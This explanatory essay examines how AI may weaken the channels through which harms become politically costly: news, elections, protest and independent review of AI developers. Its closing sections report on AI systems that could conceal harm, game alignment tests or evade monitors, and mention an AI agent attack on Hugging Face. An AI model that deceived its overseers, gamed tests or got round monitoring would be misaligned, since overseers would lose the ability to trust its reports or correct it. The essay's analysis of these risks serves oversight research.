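A country's institutions before it finds oil seem to matter a great deal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose essays *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) apply the lessons of oil to AI, cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. It found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had stable elections, an honest bureaucracy and critical newspapers before its discoveries, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

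Dictatorships with oil also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above 8,000 dollars. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt pushed Oman's ruler, like most Gulf monarchs, to build a welfare state. Neither population had a meaningful vote, and neither government depended much on its people's taxes, so the comparison supports Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on fear.

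### Voters whom the state hardly needs

Most British pensioners do no paid work and none will be called up to fight, but they vote in large numbers. Since 2011 governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest, and have almost always kept the promise. Between 2016 and 2020 they froze most benefits for people of working age, many of whom had jobs. In 2024 a new government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. It restored the payment to most of them the following year, after heavy losses in local elections. If economic usefulness decided whom governments protect, younger claimants should have fared better than pensioners.

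Pensioners have other advantages, however. Many own homes and have savings, and younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners are also numerous. A government may lose little by neglecting a small group, as Plümper and Neumayer argued about famine victims.

Maharashtra's labourers in 1973 were much poorer and had less to fall back on. Farmers and the state had little use for their labour during the drought, but the state paid them anyway. Farmers would need them again when the rains returned, but that had been true of labourers in Bengal too.

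### The argument that AI removes economic leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence society partly through explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because economies and states cannot function without them. If AI replaced most human work, the second kind of influence would shrink. A government could get its revenue from AI companies and use AI for administration and security, so it would lose less by neglecting its citizens. The paper argues that the explicit controls would weaken too, as AI took over more government work and changed the culture in which people form their opinions.

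This could happen without anyone planning a takeover, because companies and states that replaced people with AI would outcompete those that did not. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would only shift the problem, since people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Co-author David Duvenaud told Wilbin that Western states have treated people well for the past few centuries "because they've needed us".

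*The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar argument. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who holds power. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the first reason even more than oil does. Oil runs out and somebody has to pump it, but AI keeps improving and could replace workers across the whole economy, the army and the bureaucracy. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that a shift towards the revenue patterns of oil states would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

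They don't think the outcome is inevitable. They think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but argue that institutional reform alone would not be stable, so they also want technology that keeps people economically useful. They doubt that revolts would work as they did in Oman, because states with advanced AI could detect most threats and defend themselves with autonomous drones.

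In Sen's terms, most people's main endowment is their ability to work. If AI made their labor worth little, people without savings or property would be in the starvation set unless the state gave them a legal claim to an income. Their access to food would then depend on politics, even if food was plentiful.

### Published replies

Some critics accept the argument about work but not the conclusion that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments could tax what AI systems earned. It agrees that states would have less reason to serve citizens and expects power to concentrate among a few business owners and officials. This is an important correction, but it is less reassuring for people who own nothing, since landlords and traders kept their power during the famines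 in Ireland and Bengal. The reply also argues that a gradual process would give people time to notice the problem and respond, but chronic hunger in India shows that time alone does not produce a response.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) notes that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, with or without AI, but is rarely exploited because other people don't conspire to do it. It predicts that many competing AI systems and owners will keep one another in check. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which AI systems act together against humans. But famine victims often suffer from neglect, which requires no conspiracy. During the Bengal famine, ships could go elsewhere without anyone in London plotting against Bengal's fishermen.

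Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios treat the public as passive. He expects organised resistance like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. These precedents are less encouraging than he suggests, because although Parliament extended the vote in 1832, two years after the Swing Riots began, most farm labourers did not get it until 1884. Strikes also put little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers.

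Other replies propose using political power while people still have it. *Position* (2026) accepts the argument and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive. Its claim that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty overstates the evidence and is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more confident and states that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

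### Which history bears on the dispute?

The most useful cases are those in which people had only one kind of leverage, or neither.

| Group | Could they vote for the government that decided? | Did it need them? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tenants in Ireland, 1840s | Hardly any could | Very little | Mass death |
| Villagers in Bengal, 1943 | No | Little | Mass death |
| War workers in Calcutta, 1943 | No | Yes | They received cheap food |
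| Gaza's residents, 2025 | No | Very little | Famine, according to the IPC; Israel disputes this |
| Omanis, 1971–2010 | No | Little, but it feared revolt | Child deaths fell by over 90 per cent |
| Labourers in Maharashtra, 1973 | Yes | Little during the drought | Relief work on a huge scale, though with some extra deaths |
| British pensioners since 2011 | Yes | Little | Well-protected pensions |

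Maharashtra and Britain are good evidence that votes can protect people whom the economy hardly needs. But in both places, working people's taxes paid for the help, and the government still needed those workers. The AI argument concerns a society in which nearly everyone is in the pensioners' position, which no democracy has ever experienced. Norway comes closest in its finances, but oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs.

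Much therefore depends on whether a government that no longer needed its citizens could take away their vote or ignore it. Until now, a leader who wanted to overturn an election has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. If AI could do their work, Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the vote is permanent would be much less reliable.

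## What is AI doing to news, elections and protest?

Even when elections are secure, a government has little reason to act on a harm that voters never hear about. News, elections and protest are feedback channels, through which harm to people becomes known and politically damaging to those in power. AI is changing all three, and the evidence is strongest for news, where researchers have measured how many readers publishers lose to AI summaries.

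### Fewer visits to publishers

Online publishers earn most of their money from visits, through advertising and subscriptions. Since 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Readers who are satisfied with the summary don't need to visit the sites it draws on.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 per cent of the time. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search. They appeared for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word but only 8 per cent of those with one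 or two words.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid every AI Overview from a randomly chosen group. On searches where Google would have shown an Overview, this group clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.38 for people who saw the Overviews. The Overviews cut clicks by 38 per cent, but people who never saw them were just as satisfied with their searches.

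Summaries appeared in about 42 per cent of searches in the experiment. If the remaining searches led to as many clicks, the fall across all searches would be about 16 per cent. Estimates for publishers are both lower and higher. A survey of premium publishers, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that visits from Google in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10 per cent from a year earlier. The Irish Examiner's *Publishers fear chatbots and AI search summaries mean another drop in traffic* reports that search traffic to news sites fell by a third in one year. Summaries alone probably don't explain a fall that large.

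Chatbots are still a minor source of news. For its *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who used a chatbot for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source. Social media and video networks have changed news habits far more, overtaking television and publishers' own sites as the most common way to get news.

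According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google turns off AI Overviews for many searches about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead, but keeps the Overviews for background questions. Someone searching for today's flood will probably see newspaper links, while someone asking why food has become less affordable over the past year will probably see an AI summary. Reporting on slow harms may therefore lose more readers than reporting on sudden ones, though these studies did not compare losses by subject.

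### How accurately do chatbots report the news?

The loss of visits would matter less to voters if the AI answers were reliable. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 45 per cent of the 2,709 answers to have at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common, at 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent. The broadcasters were judging services that compete with them for readers, and they tested the versions available in mid-2025. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier round.

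Later results are better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. The best chatbot answered 95.6 per cent correctly, and three others scored above 90 per cent. Scores were substantially lower when the chatbots weren't given options to choose from.

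The remaining weaknesses matter for poor countries. Accuracy was 79 per cent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The test did not cover smaller Indian languages such as Odia, in which a local paper may be the only one to report a crop failure. Accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent when a question contained a subtle false assumption. A villager who asks when a relief payment will arrive, not knowing that the government has cancelled it, could get an invented date.

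Chatbots can also correct falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test in which chatbots challenged false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran more reliably than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

Chatbots may be less accurate about sudden events than slow ones. In the broadcasters' study, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, not counting sourcing, compared with 38 per cent of answers about whether climate change was getting better. But *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the charity Full Fact, found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. This can hide a slow harm, whose only sign may be a change in a figure since last year.

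### Local reporting

Much less is known about AI's effect on the local newspapers that first report a failed harvest or an empty ration shop. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers by Russell and colleagues (2025), which found that AI had written all or part of about 9 per cent of new articles. AI use was most common at smaller local papers and was rarely disclosed. AI can write up a council meeting from a transcript, but it can't visit a clinic and notice that the children are thin. We can't tell from the audit whether AI replaced reporters or gave them more time to report.

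Newsrooms with few staff are also easier to fool. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said it had stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world.

Lost search traffic could plausibly reduce local reporting, but none of these studies measures that effect. It would be hard to isolate, because the United States had already lost about a third of its newspapers in the two decades before AI Overviews became common. If publishers cut back, coverage of slow harms is especially vulnerable, because usually only a local reporter will visit the same poor district every month, while a flood attracts reporters from elsewhere.

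### Can a chatbot change voters' minds?

A government that could persuade voters not to blame it for neglecting people in distress would have less to fear from an election.

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested how far chatbots can shift opinions. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported conversations in which a chatbot argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published tests of 19 AI models on 707 British political issues. The figures below are all for people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. Those for the *Nature* experiments come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), and those for the British experiments come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Science*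 paper.

| Experiment | Participants in the experiment | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US, chatbot for Harris | About 2,300, both US groups together | 3.9 |
| US, chatbot for Trump | As above | 1.5 |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 |
| UK issues, average | 76,977 | 15.2 |
| UK issues, most persuasive design | As above | 26.5 |

The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Telling the chatbot about the person it was talking to added less than one point to the effect. About 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive designs were false or misleading, compared with 16 per cent on average.

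*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), found that AI models out-persuaded elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length.

These experiments measured the effect of chatbots on people who had agreed to talk to them about politics. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, few voters may be willing to spend nine minutes arguing with a party's chatbot.

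Voters may be easier to persuade about slow harms than sudden ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the *Nature* experiments found the largest shift on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and people who knew less about politics were easiest to persuade. Opinions of Trump and Harris moved least, because American voters already had firm views on them. Most voters know little about stunting or falling groundwater, so a chatbot could more easily convince them that the government is not to blame. An opposition party could also use a chatbot to explain why the government is responsible.

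### Invented citizens and real elections

Voters also judge what matters by what other people seem to think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that groups of cooperating AI agents could imitate human social life and manipulate beliefs across whole populations. Schroeder and different co-authors extended the warning to African countries in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

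The warning is credible, because AI accounts can already pass as people. In a heavily criticized experiment in 2024–25, researchers connected with the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum. But there is little evidence so far that swarms of AI accounts have changed what a population believes. A swarm would probably do more damage to public understanding of a slow harm, such as a gradual rise in infant deaths, than of a famine, because photographs can show that a famine is happening but not what is causing the rise in deaths.

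The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a large test of AI in campaigning. Javaid (2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*) reported that AI-generated advertisements had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by fake videos, won a Senate seat in Texas, though he might have won by more without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video linked to Russia that falsely accused him of misconduct two weeks before the election. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims to people who might have distrusted an anonymous post.

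The experiments make it plausible that AI could weaken elections as a check on governments, but no measurement shows that it has. After the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective the technology is.

### Facial recognition and protest

People without a vote can still protest, and the best evidence that AI discourages them comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the months after unrest.

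The study tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police have bought. Weather that normally encouraged unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already invested heavily in the technology. This is good evidence, but those places may also have strengthened policing in other ways. The records of unrest come from news reports, so tighter censorship could also look like fewer protests.

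In a second paper from 2023, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. The same year, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a lone demonstrator whom the Moscow police had traced with the help of facial recognition.

Surveillance has not stopped very large protests. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. In June well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, far more than in earlier years. In November 2022 a fire in the Chinese city of Ürümqi killed ten people, and crowds in many cities protested against nearly three years of Covid restrictions. The police traced some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks.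 (Infections were also spreading too fast for the policy to contain.)

The Chinese protests followed a long accumulation of grievances, but people came out together only after a sudden event. This suggests that facial recognition may do more to protect governments from anger over slow harms than from anger over sudden ones. It lets police identify individual protesters, but they can't arrest everyone in a crowd of 100,000. A campaign against contaminated water or chronic hunger usually depends on a few organisers who return month after month, and cameras can identify them. This is an inference, as Beraja and colleagues did not compare protests by cause.

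AI can help protesters too. During Kenya's 2024 protests against new taxes, a software developer built a chatbot that explained the tax bill. The president withdrew the bill after the protests turned deadly, but the chatbot was only a small part of the campaign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder form of action and found experimentally that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. A government could presumably use the same methods to discourage people from signing.

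### Forecasting hunger

AI can also reveal slow harms that would otherwise go unnoticed. Household surveys are the usual way to find out how many people are short of food, but they are expensive and often impossible during a war. Giulia Martini and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate hunger from data such as food prices, rainfall and conflict. Their models explained up to 81 per cent of the variation in how many people were eating too little. The World Food Programme uses estimates of this kind in its online hunger map to fill gaps between surveys.

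Other models are designed to predict hunger. In *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Ananth Balashankar and colleagues looked for early signs of trouble, such as reports of conflict or crop pests, in 11.2 million news articles about countries at risk of food shortages. Combining these signs with conventional data substantially improved district-level forecasts up to a year ahead in 21 countries between 2009 and 2020.

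The improvement depended on articles written by reporters. If local newspapers close, or fill their pages with text that AI has rewritten from other sources, the models will have less original reporting to use. AI's effect on news could therefore weaken forecasts of hunger as well as public pressure to prevent it.

Clinic records are a possible alternative source. Researchers working with Kenya's health ministry combined them with satellite data on vegetation to forecast acute malnutrition in children. In results published in 2025, their model scored about 0.86 when forecasting six months ahead, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Six months is long enough to order and deliver therapeutic food.

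These methods are more useful against famine than against chronic hunger. Even an accurate forecast that a third of a district's children will still be stunted next year gives newspapers nothing new to report.

Better forecasts also address only the lack of information. Donors cut aid to Somalia before the 2011 famine despite an accurate forecast. Publishing a forecast makes it harder for ministers to claim they didn't know, but someone still has to hold them accountable for ignoring it.

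### Helping reporters and officials hear more people

AI has helped reporters find harms recorded across thousands of documents. In Chicago, two small non-profit news organisations, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, investigated how the police handled missing-person cases in a 2023 series that won a Pulitzer Prize. The Invisible Institute trained a machine-learning tool to search police misconduct files, and it found 54 complaints connected with missing persons. Each complaint had looked like an isolated failure until reporters put them together and saw the pattern. Deaths from everyday hunger also tend to look isolated until someone connects them, but a tool like this only works if someone has recorded the cases and reporters can get the files.

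Politicians are also using AI to listen to voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, American campaigns are experimenting with automated text conversations, both to persuade people and to hear from more of them than staff could. Bayar's *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026) warns that the chatbots may give false information or make promises the candidate does not support.

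In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno used AI to answer questions and sort suggestions from the public when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, finishing fifth of 56 candidates. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, which won one seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026, according to *Synthetic political actors*. The party's success shows that the approach can attract voters, but not yet that it leads to better policy.

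Such tools could help most with slow harms. Thousands of messages about late wages or missing rations might reveal a problem long before it caused a visible crisis. But the poorest people are the least likely to have a phone or to expect an answer, so officials could hear more from people they already listened to.

Officials also need to know that the messages they receive come from real people. In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and an early AI model wrote the rest. The response rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails. If officials learn that many of the complaints they receive are fake, they may start to ignore the real ones too.

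## What if the source of the harm controls the reports of it?

In 1973 the government of Emperor Haile Selassie kept quiet about the famine in Wollo, though its officials had known of the crop failure since late 1972. When UNICEF staff described famine conditions in the summer of 1973, an Ethiopian official reportedly told them that foreign aid was not worth the embarrassment. The silence ended in October, when British television broadcast the journalist Jonathan Dimbleby's film *The Unknown Famine* and large donations followed. By then many of the victims were dead. Ethiopians could not vote the emperor out, but the film still damaged him. In September 1974 the officers about to depose him had Ethiopian television show it, intercut with scenes of palace luxury.

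In December 2024, as the IPC was about to announce that famine had spread to more areas of Sudan, the agriculture minister in the army-led government suspended the country's participation in the IPC system. The minister accused the IPC of producing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. The IPC published its findings anyway, but a government that leaves the system can still make the next analysis harder by keeping survey teams out.

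A funder can silence a warning as well. The same month, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network withdrew a warning about northern Gaza after the American ambassador to Israel disputed its population figures and the US aid agency asked for a retraction. The objection had some merit, because nobody knew exactly how many people were left in the area, but it came from the network's funder, an ally of Israel. In January 2025 a freeze on American foreign aid took the whole network offline until later that year.

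The World Peace Foundation found one exception, Madagascar, on a map of countries where authorities restrict data on hunger. A long drought was the only cause of the crisis there, and far fewer people died than in the other cases. This single case proves little, but it fits the idea that governments hide hunger most where they helped to cause it.

### Why many newspapers are expensive to silence

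Media capture is the control of news outlets, through ownership, payment or pressure, by those the outlets should report on. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) modelled when a government can capture the media without formal censorship. They assumed that voters cannot yet feel the effects of bad government when they vote, as is the case with many slow harms.

In the model, every outlet has proof that the politician in power has done badly. The audience for the story is worth *a*, and the outlets that publish it share this equally. Staying in office is worth *r* to the politician. Bribes are wasteful, because lawyers, secrecy and the risk of prosecution all cost something, so the politician has to spend *τ* for each unit of benefit that reaches an outlet. With *n* outlets, the politician can silence them all if

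*n × τ × a ≤ r*

Suppose the audience is worth 20, office is worth 100, and *τ* is 1. If five outlets publish, each earns 4, but an outlet that publishes while the other four keep quiet earns the full 20. The politician therefore has to pay each outlet 20 for its silence, or 100 in total. A sixth outlet would raise the total to 120, which is more than office is worth, so the politician would pay nobody and the story would come out. If *τ* were 2, even three outlets would be too expensive to silence.

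The value of *τ* depends largely on who owns the outlets. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, unless rules protect their independence, as they do at the BBC. The government can more easily reward a private owner who has other businesses, because it can adopt policies that help those businesses. For example, the car maker FIAT, which controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers until 2003, stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports.

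Figures from 88 countries are consistent with the model. Where the state owned at least 30 per cent of the newspaper market, corruption was worse and leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat caution that this does not show cause and effect, and a long-serving ruler may simply have had more time to take over newspapers.

In a more elaborate version of the model, each outlet decides how much to spend on reporters. When a scandal is easy to find, too many newsrooms learn of it for the politician to bribe them all. If finding it takes months of investigation, only the best-staffed newsrooms do, and the politician needs to pay only those few. A gradual rise in infant deaths is harder to find than a famine, so by this logic it is cheaper to hide.

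### What Peru's secret-police chief paid

In the 1990s Peru had opposition parties, regular elections, courts and a free press, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all of them. He made them sign for the money and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his records to compare the bribes. The owner of a television channel received about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician. Montesinos paid five times as much for one channel as for all the opposition politicians together.

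Montesinos paid more to bribe television channels than judges, and McMillan and Zoido concluded from this that the news media were the strongest check on the government. But the bribes show only that he thought television was worth at least what he paid. Judges may have been worth just as much to him but accepted less. In Besley and Prat's model, an outlet's price depends on the audience income it gives up by staying silent, and a judge has no such income to lose.

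The way the regime fell supports the conclusion better. In September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bought, broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Fujimori was out of office about two months later. One independent channel was enough, as the model predicts, although a video of a man handing over cash is unusually easy to understand.

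### A harm that grows while the reports stay level

Censors do not have to suppress every report of a slow harm. They only need to keep the total from rising. Suppose a harm causes 100 deaths this year and grows by 10 per cent a year. Suppose also that the share of deaths that anyone reports shrinks just fast enough to cancel the growth. After *t* years,

*true harm = 100 × 1.1ᵗ*

*share reported = 1 ÷ 1.1ᵗ*

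*reported harm = 100*

| Year | True harm | Share reported | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 121 | 83% | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 62% | 100 |
| 8 | 214 | 47% | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 39% | 100 |

By the tenth year, the harm has more than doubled, and the public has heard about none of the increase. About 750 deaths have gone unreported by then. Voters who judge mainly by the past year, as India's do, would have nothing to react to in any year. Reporters would have little to notice either, since each year the share of the harm they cover would be only about a tenth smaller than the year before.

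An exact match between the growth of a harm and the decline in its reporting is artificial. It would take someone who knew the true figure and could adjust the reports, and a source of harm that controls the reporting might be able to do this. But part of the effect can happen without any plan. The long decline in American newspapers, for example, has averaged roughly 2 per cent a year. If coverage of some harm fell at the same rate, it would hide growth in that harm of about 2 per cent a year.

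A second count with different gaps would reveal the problem. For example, a household survey in the tenth year would find 259 deaths. People who had seen only the old reports might then think the harm had appeared suddenly and blame whoever had just taken office.

### When the owners of AI systems shape the news

AI could give its owners the kind of influence that newspaper owners have had. A company whose chatbot or search engine answers questions about the news can leave a subject out, play it down or choose friendlier sources. If the subject is harm caused by the company's own products, it can do this without bribing anyone, though it has to accept losing some of the audience.

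There was a small precedent in February 2025, when users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and said an employee had made it without approval. Users discovered it quickly because they could get Grok to show them its instructions. A preference that a company had built in through training would be much harder to find.

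Besley and Prat's model is a reason to count the companies behind the answers as well as the outlets that display them. If 200 news sites and apps all rely on models from three companies, the number of independent sources is closer to three than to 200. AI companies can also pay traditional publishers. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to license articles from News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, in a deal that the Journal reported could be worth more than 250 million dollars over five years. There is no good evidence that this ordinary business deal has softened coverage of OpenAI, but it gives the publisher something to lose, as FIAT had.

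Competition is the best protection. If one company's product is harming people, its rivals can attract users by saying so, and models that anyone can download make it cheaper to start a new service. Most people also still get their news from sources other than AI. Competition protects the public less well against a harm that all AI companies cause. If AI were gradually lowering wages across the economy, every large developer would have the same reason to play it down.

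### When AI systems write the reports

A misaligned AI system, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, could conceal harm even if its owners wanted to know the truth. This problem differs from capture by owners because no person has to want the deception, and competition between companies does not solve it.

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring of how the company's staff use its Claude models and includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. The review supplements human judgement, but if a company came to depend on such reviews, a fault in the model could affect both its behaviour and the report on that behaviour. Ten monitors running on copies of one model might all miss the same problem, so they would count as roughly one outlet in Besley and Prat's terms. Besley and Prat also assume that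 outlets can hide news but cannot invent it, whereas an AI system that writes reports can do both.

An AI system can give a false picture of itself without intending to deceive, because training rewards it for doing well on tests, much as the Chinese government promoted officials who reported false harvests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the tests.

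So far, AI systems have not been good at hiding what they do. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In one case he links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although staff did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. This is reassuring about known incidents, but the record would leave out any that a system had successfully concealed, just as a database of famines would leave out concealed famines. Rein recommends protecting the tools that record AI behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

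### Who checks the developers?

Most of what the public knows about the risks of the most advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. A few outside organisations now check some of the companies' claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

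The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the terms of that review let the company redact their text or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. That is some evidence of good faith, but if Anthropic had blocked a review, readers could not have known about it.

Anthropic had by then announced better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited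 redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

A case from November shows how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, though METR had the right to tell readers that evidence was missing. Unlike readers of the reports in the illustration above, METR's readers know that evidence is missing,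 but they still have to take METR's word for what it shows.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
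- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the plan).
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

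Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

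Access during development matters because some harm happens before a product exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier.

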